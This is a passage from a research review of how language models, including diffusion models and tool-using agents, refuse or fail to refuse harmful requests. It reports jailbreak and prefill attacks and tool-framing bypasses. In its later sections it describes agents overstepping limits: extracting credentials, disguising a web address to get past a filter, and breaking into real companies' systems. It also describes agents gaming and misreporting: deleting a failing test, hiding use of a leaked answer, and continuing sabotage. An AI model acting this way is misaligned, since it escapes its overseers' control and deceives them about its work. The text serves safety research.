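The decoding rule also affected whether the model refused or complied. Fixing the most confident predictions first favoured compliance. Choosing positions at random reduced harmful replies by about 10 percentage points on one set of jailbreaks, but made the text less fluent. The network's weights were the same in both cases, so a refusal signal can fail to produce a refusal partly because of the program that turns predictions into text.

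### When and where the model commits

A token-by-token model chooses the first words of its reply first, but a diffusion model can choose later words before earlier ones. Wang and colleagues used this to place a short phrase among the masks at different points in a 128-token reply, before the first denoising step. The phrase was either a refusal or a promise of a list of steps. The figures are the share of harmful requests that received a harmful reply.

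| Model and phrase | No phrase | At the start | Halfway | Three-quarters through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA base, refusing | 86.3% | 7.7% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| Dream base, refusing | 66.5% | 10.9% | 48.6% | 60.4% |
| LLaDA chat, complying | 1.3% | 93.9% | 38.3% | 29.7% |
| Dream chat, complying | 1.9% | 74.1% | 5.1% | 5.1% |

In every case, the phrase was in place before the model generated any other word, so the differences along each row come from the phrase's position. In LLaDA, a complying phrase had a large effect even late in the reply. One reply opened with a full refusal, reached the inserted phrase and then gave harmful instructions. In Dream, most of the effect was gone when the phrase was placed halfway through the reply. Wang and colleagues conclude that commitments made early in generation matter wherever they appear in the reply, which fits LLaDA much better than Dream.

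They also tested the effect of single refusal words on 100 harmful prompts of mixed difficulty. At one chosen step, they checked the model's predictions and, if "sorry" or "can't" was the most likely token at any position, committed it there immediately. Doing this in the first few steps lowered the rate of harmful replies in the base models, but doing it after about the eighth step made little difference. The chat models also benefited less from later interventions. But the procedure did nothing when neither word was the most likely token at any position, which may have happened more often at later steps. Part of the apparent decline in benefit could therefore come from intervening on fewer replies.

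Li and colleagues ran a version without this problem. They forced the first word of LLaDA's reply to be "Sorry" at a chosen step, whatever the model was predicting. Over 64 steps, inserting the word later again helped less, and an early insertion reduced harmful replies by about 23 percentage points more than one in the middle.

### Fixing refusal words before they fade

If persistent signals lead to safe replies, fixing refusal words while they are still likely should help. The defence that Wang and colleagues built, Refusal-Aware Early Commitment, watches the first eight positions during the first eight steps. It fixes the most likely refusal word at a position if three conditions hold for three steps in a row:

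- refusal-token mass is above the threshold
- refusal-token mass exceeds the mass of complying words such as "sure" by at least 0.001
- at least one refusal word is among the ten most likely tokens.

It does this at most twice per reply and needs no retraining.

The gains were modest for LLaDA and proportionally larger for Dream. On a standard set of harmful requests, the rate of harmful replies fell from 28.8% to 23.3% in LLaDA and from 10% to 5.3% in Dream. On an adversarial version of the same set, which mixes fixed text with masks for the model to fill, the rate fell from 40.5% to 34% in LLaDA and from 26.5% to 12.8% in Dream. Scores on mathematics problems and news classification hardly changed, but neither test measures whether the models had started to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

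The researchers varied the number of consecutive steps that the defence required and tested LLaDA on 100 adversarial prompts. LLaDA gave 7, 8, 6 and 5 harmful replies when the requirement was one, two, three and four steps, compared with 8 without the defence. These differences are too small to show that waiting for a lasting signal works better than acting on the first one. The choice of words had a clearer effect, since fixing complying words instead raised the number of harmful replies to 12.

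### Whether the early steps decide

*A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) provides independent support for the emphasis on early steps. It repeated the comparison behind shallow safety alignment, but followed the order in which LLaDA fills positions. It gave the chat and base versions the same partly completed harmful replies and measured how far their predictions diverged. The divergence was high in the first steps and faded quickly, whether the model filled positions from left to right, by confidence or at random. Random filling scatters early tokens across the reply, so the decline follows the order of the steps rather than the order of the words. As with the original comparison, low divergence doesn't show that no constraint is left.

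Yamabe and Sakuma (2025), in *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, seem at first to report the opposite, because their intervention worked better when it came later. They ran LLaDA to a chosen step, replaced its draft with a harmful answer written by another model, masked most of that answer, and let LLaDA finish. They used 128 steps for 128 tokens, so a later intervention also left more harmful tokens in place, roughly one for each step completed.

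| Harmful tokens left in place (approximate) | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 4 | 44% |
| 8 | 69% |
| 16 | 89% |
| 32 | 97% |

The later interventions were stronger because they inserted more text. In Llama-2, most of the rise came with the first few prefilled tokens. The steady rise in LLaDA looks more like a constraint that weakens as more text is inserted. But tokens scattered across a whole answer reveal much more of its content than an opening does, and 32 of them make up a quarter of the reply. After Yamabe and Sakuma trained LLaDA to recover from such states, harmful replies fell to 8% with about 16 harmful tokens in place, so the architecture doesn't prevent a refusal at later steps.

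The model can also switch from agreement to refusal without special training. In *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked LLaDA-1.5, a later version, with text that a program had optimised to elicit agreement. Words such as "Sure" often appeared in early drafts, but the final reply was usually a refusal, and only 16% of attacks succeeded. The usual decoding rule never changes a fixed token, so the words that disappeared were presumably predictions the model had not yet fixed.

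He and colleagues also sampled complete replies from each step, and the share containing a phrase typical of refusals rose as denoising went on. Some of that rise may only reflect drafts becoming coherent enough to contain a recognisable phrase. Still, an early tendency towards compliance evidently doesn't determine the outcome while the important positions remain masked.

### Likely words and recognised harm

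Refusal-token mass measures only how likely the model is to write certain words. A model could represent harm clearly while giving "sorry" almost no probability.

Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Beyond the Prompt*. They trained a probe to separate harmful requests from harmless ones using the activations at the reply positions, and applied it while every position was still masked. The median score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.9999 for harmful requests that the model refused, 0.998 for 1,575 harmful requests that it went on to answer, and 0.008 for 22 harmless requests that it refused. If the probe had been detecting a coming refusal, it should have scored the refused harmless requests high and the answered harmful ones low.

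The separation was incomplete. A tenth of the harmful requests that the model answered scored 0.06 or less, so sometimes either the model did not represent the harm or the probe failed to detect it. A tenth of the harmless requests that the model refused scored above 0.9, which suggests that the probe also detects some activity related to refusal. Hazimeh and colleagues also found that a probe trained at one denoising step could perform much worse at another. If a probe's score falls during denoising, the representation may therefore have changed form rather than disappeared.

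### What carries over to token-by-token models

Several of these findings, such as the strong influence of opening words, match what researchers have seen in ordinary chat models. Dream may have inherited some of this behaviour from Qwen2.5, the token-by-token model its developers started from. Jeung and colleagues suggest that this origin biases Dream towards writing forwards, which might also explain why a phrase placed late in its reply had so little effect. LLaDA is less likely to have inherited the behaviour, because its developers pretrained it on masked text.

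The phrase experiment also helps explain why opening with a refusal is so effective. A refusal at the start of LLaDA's reply protected the base model far better than the same refusal placed later, even though both were fixed before the model generated the rest of the reply. An opening therefore has influence because of its position in the text, and not only because it is written first. Experiments on token-by-token models cannot separate these two effects.

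Token-by-token models have no direct counterpart to persistence. They produce one output distribution per position, so there is no series of drafts in which a refusal word could stay likely or fade. Tracking the probability of refusal words from one token to the next measures something else, because each reading is for a different position and the text has changed in between. Tracking it through the layers of a single step is closer but requires a vocabulary lens. The defence doesn't carry over directly either, because a diffusion model can fix "sorry" at the start of a reply after filling in later words, while a token-by-token model can only add a refusal after the text it has already written.

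## Tool calls: when a model refuses in words and acts anyway

A tool call is structured text in which a model names a function and fills in its inputs, such as a function that retrieves medical records and a patient number. The model writes the call one token at a time, like any other text. A program outside the model then runs the function and adds the result to the conversation. Developers call a model that works this way an agent.

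A harmful tool call is harder to undo than a harmful sentence. When Claude 3.5 Haiku began refusing after its first sentence about bombs, the refusal at least limited how much it explained. But once a program has run a call, it may have transferred money or deleted a file, whatever the model writes next. The constraint therefore has to stop the model before it completes the call, which may be only a few dozen tokens long.

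A model's choice of tool can form before it writes anything. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, averaged a model's activations at the last prompt token over two or three requests for each tool. They added the difference between two tools' averages to the activations for a new request. In eight models, this switched the call to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of pairs. Without the change, the models named that tool at most 1% of the time.

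The researchers made the change at the last layer, so it could directly affect only the first token of the tool's name. When two names began with the same word, no switch between them succeeded. When applied in the middle layers of three models, the same method worked better than raising the score of the tool's name, so part of the choice happens before the output layer. But the researchers had already started each reply with the opening of a tool call, so the experiment shows only how a model chooses between tools once it is already making a call.

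### Refusals that accompany a forbidden call

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how often a model refuses in text but still attempts the forbidden action. They tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with simulated tools in six regulated fields, such as finance and education. They counted a divergence when a model attempted at least one forbidden tool call but refused in its final message and revealed no private data there.

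All six models sometimes refused in words but attempted the forbidden call anyway. They did so in 219 runs, about 5%, even when the system prompt told them to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had done so in 7% of the runs where it refused.

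Claude's rate is low partly because it seldom used tools. Under a neutral system prompt, it made no tool calls in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

These results are also hard to interpret because the final message comes after all the tool calls. A model might retrieve some records, see that they are private and then decline to share them. In that case, it would have recognized the problem only after making the call. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this possibility and argue that the call is a violation in any case. That is a good reason to count it as a safety failure, but it doesn't establish whether the constraint was active when the model made the call.

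In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) examined the turn in which the model makes the call. They gave seven open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, a single tool that fetches a web page. Each harmful request included a web address and asked the model to use the page for a harmful purpose. In about 34% of the calls, the model wrote a refusal in the same turn, after making the call but before seeing the page, so nothing the tool returned could have prompted the refusal.

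Such refusals also did not always last. In Mistral-Nemo-12B, 47% of harmful calls came with a refusal, and 87% led to a harmful answer once the model had read the page. So at least a third of its harmful calls must have come with a refusal and still led to a harmful answer.

One possible explanation is that finishing the call removes some of the pressure against refusing. Claude 3.5 Haiku could refuse more easily once it had finished a sentence, and the end of a call may be a similar opportunity to refuse. Resampling from several points before, during and after a call would test this.

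A model may sometimes refuse in words and still make a tool call because it misunderstands the interface. In one example from *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 declined to open a restricted legal file, offered to demonstrate how it would use the tool, and wrote that it had only simulated the call. But its output contained a valid call for the privileged file, and a program that runs tool calls would treat it like any other.

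### The same request with and without tools

Gupta and colleagues also compared how models respond to a request in ordinary chat and when they have tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful and half harmless. The prompts came in matched sets of three, with one for ordinary chat, one for a model with tools, and one that added pressure or jailbreak-style wording to the tool version. They varied the phrasing and the system prompt, and used twenty fixed rules to identify unsafe tool calls, such as a request for protected health information or a trade without the required approval.

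Their main measure, conditioned divergence, covers only requests that the model refused in chat:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools}}{\text{requests refused in chat}}$$

Qwen3-14B, for instance, refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat but made unsafe calls for about 150 of those 289 when it had tools, a divergence of 52%.

| Model | Refused in chat | Divergence with tools | Divergence with tools and added pressure |
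|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

A high refusal rate in chat did not predict safe behaviour with tools. Switching from chat to tools made much more difference than adding pressure. Command R7B called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe, so a low rate of tool calls can be misleading.

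Other comparisons found similar gaps. *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* reports that rewording harmful requests as tool operations reduced refusals from 85% to 45% in GPT-OSS-20B and from 81% to 70% in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested a rule in the prompt that limited each bank transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting larger sums. Llama 3.1 70B never broke the rule in text. When given a transfer tool, it made or attempted prohibited transfers in 63% of baseline cases, and in 85% when the prompt described the transfer as an internal adjustment.

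In one example from the same study, a model refused in chat to transfer $2,000 because the sum exceeded the limit. When it had the tool, it made two transfers of $1,000. The model could evidently apply the rule in chat, so ignorance of the rule cannot explain the violation. But the limit was a rule in the prompt, and a model's trained refusal of harmful requests could fail for different reasons.

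Gupta and colleagues explicitly mentioned the tools in their prompts for models that had them, so the wording could have caused some of the gap. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, separated the possible causes by keeping the original request the same and changing only the system prompt, the available tools and a closing instruction, in stages. The requests came from AgentHarm, a collection of harmful tasks for agents. These are the refusal rates for four of the eight models.

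| Model | Ordinary chat | Told that it is an agent, but given no tools | Given tools, but told to answer in prose | Given tools and told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 85.0% | 78.0% |

Telling a model that it was an agent had little consistent effect. Making tools available accounted for 35% to 88% of the eventual fall in refusals, even though the closing instruction asked for prose. But the system prompt in that condition still encouraged tool calls. Without that encouragement, their availability accounted for 23% to 62% of the fall. Having tools available therefore weakens refusal by itself, and an instruction to act usually weakens it further.

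In chat, another language model judged whether a reply was a refusal, while with tools the researchers checked whether the model had called the harmful function. Some of the gap could come from this change in scoring, so its size is less certain than its existence. Rodríguez and colleagues also tested 250 requests to disclose someone's private information. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 0.4%, but GPT-OSS-20B's did not change significantly.

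### Whether the refusal signal is missing

The simplest explanation would be that the refusal signal is strong in chat but weak when the model chooses an action. To test this, Gupta and colleagues calculated a refusal direction in each model from the difference between harmful and harmless chat requests, then measured activity along that direction at the last token before the reply. With tools available, the average reading for harmful requests fell in four of the five models, all but Llama-3.1-70B. Lower readings also predicted unsafe calls in all five. When a prompt that led to an unsafe call was compared with one that didn't, it had the lower reading 76% to 86% of the time.

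The researchers then restored the signal for each harmful request made with tools by replacing the reading with its value from the matching chat request.

| Model | Unsafe calls that disappeared | Model made a safe call instead | Model made no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 9% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Command R7B | 34% | 6% | 29% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 90% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13% | 3% | 9% |

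If a weak signal fully explained the unsafe calls, restoring it should make the model act as it does in chat. Some unsafe calls would remain, because the models also accept some harmful requests in chat. In the main experiment, about 72% of Qwen's unsafe calls came from requests it had refused in chat, so restoring the signal should have prevented roughly that share, but it prevented 24%. Something else must have allowed most of the calls, such as stronger pressure to act or a part of the refusal process that this direction does not capture.

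Gemma's result does not support the simple explanation. Only about half of its unsafe calls came from requests it had refused in chat, so a return to its chat behaviour would not fully explain a 90% reduction. Nearly all of the reduction came from Gemma making no call, which suggests that the change interfered with tool use in general. In all five models, 80% to 96% of the calls remaining after the restoration were unsafe, so the direction influenced whether a model acted much more than which action it chose.

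The experiment tests only one direction at one late layer, and the direction is a questionable measure of refusal in some models. Removing it reduced refusals in chat for Command R7B, Mistral and Llama, but increased them for Qwen and Gemma. The result counts against an explanation based on this one direction, but a more complete refusal signal, spread across several directions or layers, could still be missing when the model makes the tool call.

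The fall in the signal may also have little to do with safety. Rodríguez and colleagues measured how far adding tools and an instruction to act moved activations along a harm direction, calculated in a similar way, and compared this with the movement along 400 random directions in each model. The movement along the harm direction ranked between the 26th and 60th percentiles in every model, which is about typical for a random direction. A change of setting shifts many activations at once. Similarly, harmless prefills lowered the harm reading in Kwon's experiment.

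That general shift would not explain why lower readings predicted unsafe calls when tools were available throughout. But a low reading may just mean that the request looks less harmful, and a model is more likely to carry out such a request in any setting.

### Recognised harm and a higher threshold for refusal

In the eight models that Rodríguez and colleagues tested, a harm direction calculated from chat could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones when the models had tools. It ranked a harmful request above a harmless one between 76% and 91% of the time. However, the direction that best separated the two groups had changed, and its cosine similarity with the chat direction was between 0.22 and 0.71.

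The relationship between harm and refusal changed more. In chat, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests, including those with low harm readings. With tools, they usually accepted requests with low readings and refused only when the reading was much higher. Among the third of harmful requests with the lowest readings, the refusal rate was 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in chat.

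An outweighed constraint would produce a higher threshold for refusal. If an available tool raises the score for acting, just as a committed opening raises the score for continuing, the model has to detect more harm before refusal becomes more likely than acting.

The experiment can't confirm that tools add pressure in this way, because a weaker connection between recognising harm and refusing would also raise the threshold. The comparison also assumes that a given harm reading means the same thing in both settings, which is uncertain because adding tools shifts the activations in general. But under either explanation, the model can recognise the harm and still make the harmful call.

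The experiments on web pages support this view. Nawal and colleagues found that six of their seven models called the tool for 44% to 90% of harmful requests, but for more than 99% of harmless requests to summarise the same pages. The seventh, Mistral-7B, called it for 8% of the harmful requests and 95% of the harmless ones. The models therefore distinguished between the two kinds of request before using the tool, and the safety constraint prevented only some of the harmful calls.

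Tool calls depended more on the requested action than on its subject. When the researchers replaced the harmful action in a request with a neutral one, such as describing or explaining, calls increased by an average of 19 percentage points. Replacing the harmful subject increased them by 8. Similarly, in the bomb jailbreak, activity about making a bomb led Claude 3.5 Haiku to refuse, but more general bomb-related activity did not. Changing the action also changes the vocabulary and sometimes makes a request less natural, so the change in meaning may not account for all 19 points.

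A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it recognized the risk before acting. Cartagena and Teixeira used a keyword search to classify the 254 runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted forbidden calls. In 222 of them, the model acknowledged the risk in its reasoning and went ahead anyway. In one, Claude identified a jailbreak, decided not to adopt the requested persona, and then tried to read four production passwords and keys. It reasoned that the tools' own access controls could determine whether the user had permission. The keyword counts are approximate, but late recognition can't explain this example, because Claude identified the jailbreak before it attempted the calls.

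Qi and colleagues found that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply. A tool call can begin at the first token, so these results suggest that refusals can fail even where that training has the most influence on ordinary text. One reason may be that developers mostly teach models to prefer an apology to a harmful answer in prose, and less often to prefer an apology to a harmful tool call.

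### Whether safety training in text reaches tool calls

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that writing text and choosing tool calls depend on partly separate processes, and that safety training has mainly affected the first. They cite runs in which GPT-5.2 replaced private data in its text with placeholders such as "[REDACTED]" but put the real values in its tool calls. This evidence is behavioural, and they did not examine activations. A simpler explanation is that the model had learned to redact what a user reads, and that the tools needed real values to work.

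Rodríguez and colleagues found some evidence inside the models that the harm reading depends on partly different components in chat and with tools. In each of seven models, they identified one set of neurons (individual units in the MLP layers) that contributed more to the harm reading in chat and another that contributed more with tools. Disabling a large enough set reduced the harm reading more in the setting where those neurons had contributed more. This did not consistently hold for attention heads. The experiment measured only the harm reading, so it doesn't show that the two settings use different neurons to turn recognised harm into a refusal.

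Refusals were also easier to break with tools than in chat. For each model, the researchers chose 8 to 12 requests that it refused in both settings, then used a program to search for added text that would make it comply. Within 40 search steps, the program broke all of Llama-3.1-70B's refusals with tools and none in chat. Refusals broke more often with tools in all seven models tested, though the gap was only 8 percentage points in Ministral-3-8B. Part of the gap may reflect how easy each search target was to reach, since the program sought a harmful call with tools but an agreeable opening in chat.

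If refusing in text and deciding to call a tool were completely separate processes, changing the first should leave the second unchanged. Nawal and colleagues first tested this by steering. They calculated a refusal direction without any tools present, added it just before the model decided whether to call one, and compared the effect with that of a random direction. Adding the refusal direction reduced harmful calls by 71 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B, 33 in Hermes-3-8B and 6 in Llama-3.1-8B, but increased them by 12 in Qwen2.5-7B. The test was uninformative in the other three models, either because the random direction already produced an extreme result or because the model hardly ever made calls.

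The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. None of the examples included tools. They tested the fine-tuned models on different harmful requests and checked that these models would still fetch a page to summarise it.

| Model | Harmful requests that led to a call | Harmless requests that led to a call after training |
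|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% → 50.7% | 99.0% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5% → 29.7% | 94.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% → 28.4% | 95.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% → 28.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% → 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% → 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% → 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the first three models, harmful calls fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points, with little loss of harmless tool use. Learning to refuse in text can therefore affect whether a model acts, which is hard to explain if the two are completely separate. These models still made calls for between 28% and 51% of the harmful requests.

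The other results are harder to interpret. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls but also fewer harmless ones. Granite and Mistral-7B stopped using the tool, so their lack of harmful calls isn't evidence of refusal. Qwen2.5-7B began to repeat tool-call tokens. The researchers used the same training settings for every model and trained each one only once, so different settings might have worked better. Training a second set of models on the harmless examples alone would show how much of the successful reductions came from training on the refusals.

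Preventing a tool call does not always prevent the harm. Even before this training, Mistral-7B rarely fetched the page for a harmful request, but about 65% of its replies without a call were harmful. The tool in these experiments could only read pages, so the model could often answer from what it already knew. No one has tested whether training a model to refuse in text would also reduce calls that send money or delete files.

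## Frontier agents that represent an action as forbidden while taking it

In most of the tool-call experiments, a user asked for something harmful. An agent can also take a forbidden action during an ordinary task because doing so would get the task done. Anthropic has published cases of this in its own models, some with measurements of the model's internal activity as it acted.

Many of the readings come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), a report on the model's testing. The researchers used sparse autoencoder features and also a newer tool, the activation verbaliser, which is a version of the model trained to describe the activations at one token in a sentence or two. The verbaliser can produce false details, so they trusted a description mainly when the same concept recurred across many tokens. They worked with early versions of the model and believe its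 most aggressive behaviour is much rarer in the final version.

### Readings taken during the act

In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit a signed change, which needed a credential the model didn't have. The model reported this, and the user objected that it had managed before. The model then looked for credentials in increasingly intrusive ways, and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it.

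A feature for security risks became active at the first intrusive step and grew stronger as the search went on. Another, for unsafe and risky code, peaked when the model proposed tools for reading the memory. Features for persisting after failure and trying a fallback were also active, and one that responds to words like "jackpot" strengthened with each partial success. Anthropic speculates that the drive to accomplish the user's goal outweighed the model's assessment of the risk. The readings are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. They show that the model represented its actions as unsafe, but it's unclear whether it also represented them as wrong.

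In a second session, a safety classifier, a separate program that checks an agent's actions, stopped the model from putting a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model agreed that the block was right, but then planned to leave a place in the script where the user could add the same setting. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active as it wrote the plan, although the text mentioned none of these. But the verbaliser's output described the model as treating the workaround as legitimate because the user would make the decision. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked getting around a check, not a judgement that doing so was wrong. The classifier blocked the second attempt as well, and the model then wrote a clean script.

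One case makes it less likely that features like these respond only to the subject of a task, as a security feature might during any work on passwords. The researchers had told the model not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, the model wrote a search that was too broad and returned the answer. No concerning feature was active as it wrote the search. Once the answer was visible, features for cheating and for holding privileged information became strongly active. The model submitted the leaked number and widened its margin of error so that the result would not look suspicious.

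The search seems to have been an accident, and the wrongdoing was using and hiding the answer. The features therefore appeared before the forbidden act, which is evidence against the idea that the model recognized the act as forbidden only after committing it. Cover-ups of this kind were rare, and Anthropic has not seen them in the final version.

In another case, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a sixth, previously passing test. The model deleted that test's file, on the grounds that deleting a file is different from modifying one, and later reported success without mentioning the deletion. A feature for self-aware rule-breaking was active during the deletion, along with features for potentially illegal or harmful actions.

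The verbaliser also described thoughts about a grader at roughly 10% of tokens, including worry about a penalty just after the deletion. The model wrote nothing about grading, although its instructions mentioned a reward for passing tests. No autoencoder feature confirmed the grader readings, which Anthropic attributes to limits of its autoencoder. The researchers did not test whether this hidden awareness of a grader affected what the model did, and they report no intervention on the rule-breaking feature in this case. Worry about a penalty also differs from a constraint against breaking the rule, because it could just as well lead a model to hide what it had done.

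### How one feature can restrain an action and promote it

The researchers did intervene in the credential search. Amplifying the feature for unsafe and risky code made the search much rarer, often because the model called the task unsafe and declined to continue. Suppressing the feature also made the search rarer, in this case because the model no longer considered the intrusive steps and worked on the task by ordinary means.

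In some other settings, moderately amplifying a feature of this kind made the misaligned action more common, and refusals took over only at higher strengths. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the idea of the action and a negative connotation, so amplifying it mainly brings the action to mind at low strength, while at high strength the connotation triggers a refusal. As evidence, the researchers compared the feature with directions for emotions, derived from stories about characters feeling them. The ten most similar emotions were all negative and agitated, but the similarity was weak, with a cosine of 0.13 for the top three, "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged".

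An invented example shows how the two effects could combine. A model has three options, and $s$ is the strength of the feature. Working by ordinary means always scores 2, the forbidden action scores $s$, and refusing scores $3s - 6$. Softmax converts these scores into the following probabilities.

| Feature strength | Ordinary means | Forbidden action | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
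| 0 | 88% | 12% | 0% |
| 2 | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| 4 | 2% | 12% | 87% |

Amplifying the feature from 0 to 2 makes a model more likely to take the forbidden action. If the feature starts at 2, raising or lowering it makes the model less likely to take the action, as in the credential search. Whether the representation restrains or promotes the action depends on how prominent the idea already is and how close the model is to refusing.

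Similarly, in the bomb jailbreak, amplifying the "make a bomb" features led to refusal far more reliably than leaving them at their natural strength.

At moderate strength, such a feature may be part of why the model considered the forbidden action, so a monitor that detects it during the action has not shown that a constraint is active. Removing the feature could make an agent safer in one task by keeping it from considering the action, but less safe in another by making it less likely to refuse.

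### Whether the agent stops to think

Anthropic also studied destructive actions, which are hard to reverse and not authorised by the user, such as deleting files or changing a live database to answer a simple question. The researchers took real coding sessions in which Claude had taken such actions, cut them off just before the action, and resampled what Mythos Preview did next. It was generally less likely to act destructively if it wrote out reasoning first, apparently because the reasoning made the risks more prominent.

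Steering the model along directions for positive emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" led to less reasoning and more destruction. Steering it toward frustration, paranoia, or traits such as "cautious", "analytical" and "perfectionist" led to more reasoning and less destruction. Unsteered sessions showed the same pattern. The steps before a destructive action had more activity along the positive-emotion directions, and less along the directions for negative emotions and careful traits, than similar sessions in which the model paused to reason.

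This suggests that much of the restraint came from a check that the model ran only some of the time. If so, the constraint could be intact in the weights and still have little influence on a given action, because nothing prompted the model to consider it. But steering affects many things at once, so the extra reasoning may not explain the whole change in behaviour.

Training may also have strengthened the pressure to act against these constraints. The researchers had the final model and the pretrained model it came from continue transcripts cut just before a misaligned action. Cheating on tasks and exceeding instructions increased the most between the pretrained and final models, while deception and destructive actions fell modestly. The comparison is rough because the pretrained model may only be continuing misconduct already in the transcript.

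The researchers had trouble linking these changes to particular features because a feature's causal effect often changed during training. They had more success searching the training data for key phrases and commands, and in some cases found examples that had directly reinforced closely related behaviour. An agent trained this way could break a rule more often without having lost its constraint.

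### The same pattern in Mythos 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different external safeguards, reports more cases of this kind. In one test, the system prompt forbade direct internet access, and a filter rejected the model's first attempt to fetch some figures. The model's next command disguised the web address. Its written reasoning presented this step as a check on whether the network was reachable, but the verbaliser described it as a deliberate trick to get past the filter. As Anthropic warns, such a description shows that the model associated the concept with its situation, not that it reasoned about the concept or acted on it.

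Sometimes the written reasoning is enough to reveal the constraint. In another test, a security rule blocked the model's own route, and the model then found a colleague's credential. It wrote that using the credential was "ethically questionable", questioned whether it should be doing this, and then used it. The constraint appeared at least in the written reasoning, as it did in some of the small reasoning models that stated a rule and overrode it.

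Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in simulated businesses, saw something similar when Fable 5 competed with other models to run vending machines. Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", then pursued it under the name of market stabilisation. It refused to commit insurance fraud, even under pressure, so knowing that the business was simulated did not remove its constraints altogether. One would expect a constraint to prevent some actions and not others if its strength varied with the offence and the pressure against it varied with the expected gain.

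The UK AI Security Institute tested whether Mythos 5 would continue sabotage that someone else had written into its history. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage in 14% of cases, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. It did not compromise safety research in the tests without such a history. Continuing the sabotage resembles falling for a prefill attack in which the prefilled material is whole actions, and Anthropic also found Mythos 5 somewhat more vulnerable to ordinary prefills than other recent Claude models.

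Such behaviour was uncommon in normal use. Anthropic flagged destructive actions in 1% to 2% of internal coding sessions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, reports that the model was less likely to ignore explicit constraints than earlier models were. Monitoring still caught it working around classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

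### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

Between January and July 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during capture-the-flag exercises, which test hacking ability by having a model break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) attributed the first three incidents mainly to the models' false belief that real systems were part of the exercise, so the failure was closer to an operational mistake than to misalignment. On this account, the constraint was absent because the models saw nothing in the situation that required it.

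In September, Anthropic withdrew that claim, and the researchers wrote that they should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from its statements. They had since questioned the models at many points in the transcripts, resampled from edited versions of the transcripts, and read the models' activations. They now attributed the incidents to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

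The revision also raises the possibility that the model discounted the constraint, meaning that it registered the reason to stop but treated it as not applying. A constraint is outweighed if the model treats it as applying but other considerations prevail. Removing the excuse for setting the constraint aside should restore a discounted constraint, while an outweighed one needs more support or less pressure against it. The three models that Anthropic studied in depth responded differently to such changes.

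### Opus 4.7 and the question it didn't ask

After failing to find the flag on its practice target, Claude Opus 4.7 discovered a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, and took and altered user records there. It had explicitly noted in its reasoning that the site was real. When the researchers interrupted the transcript to question the model, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that the model was authorised to access the system. When they asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model always acknowledged that its actions were not permitted.

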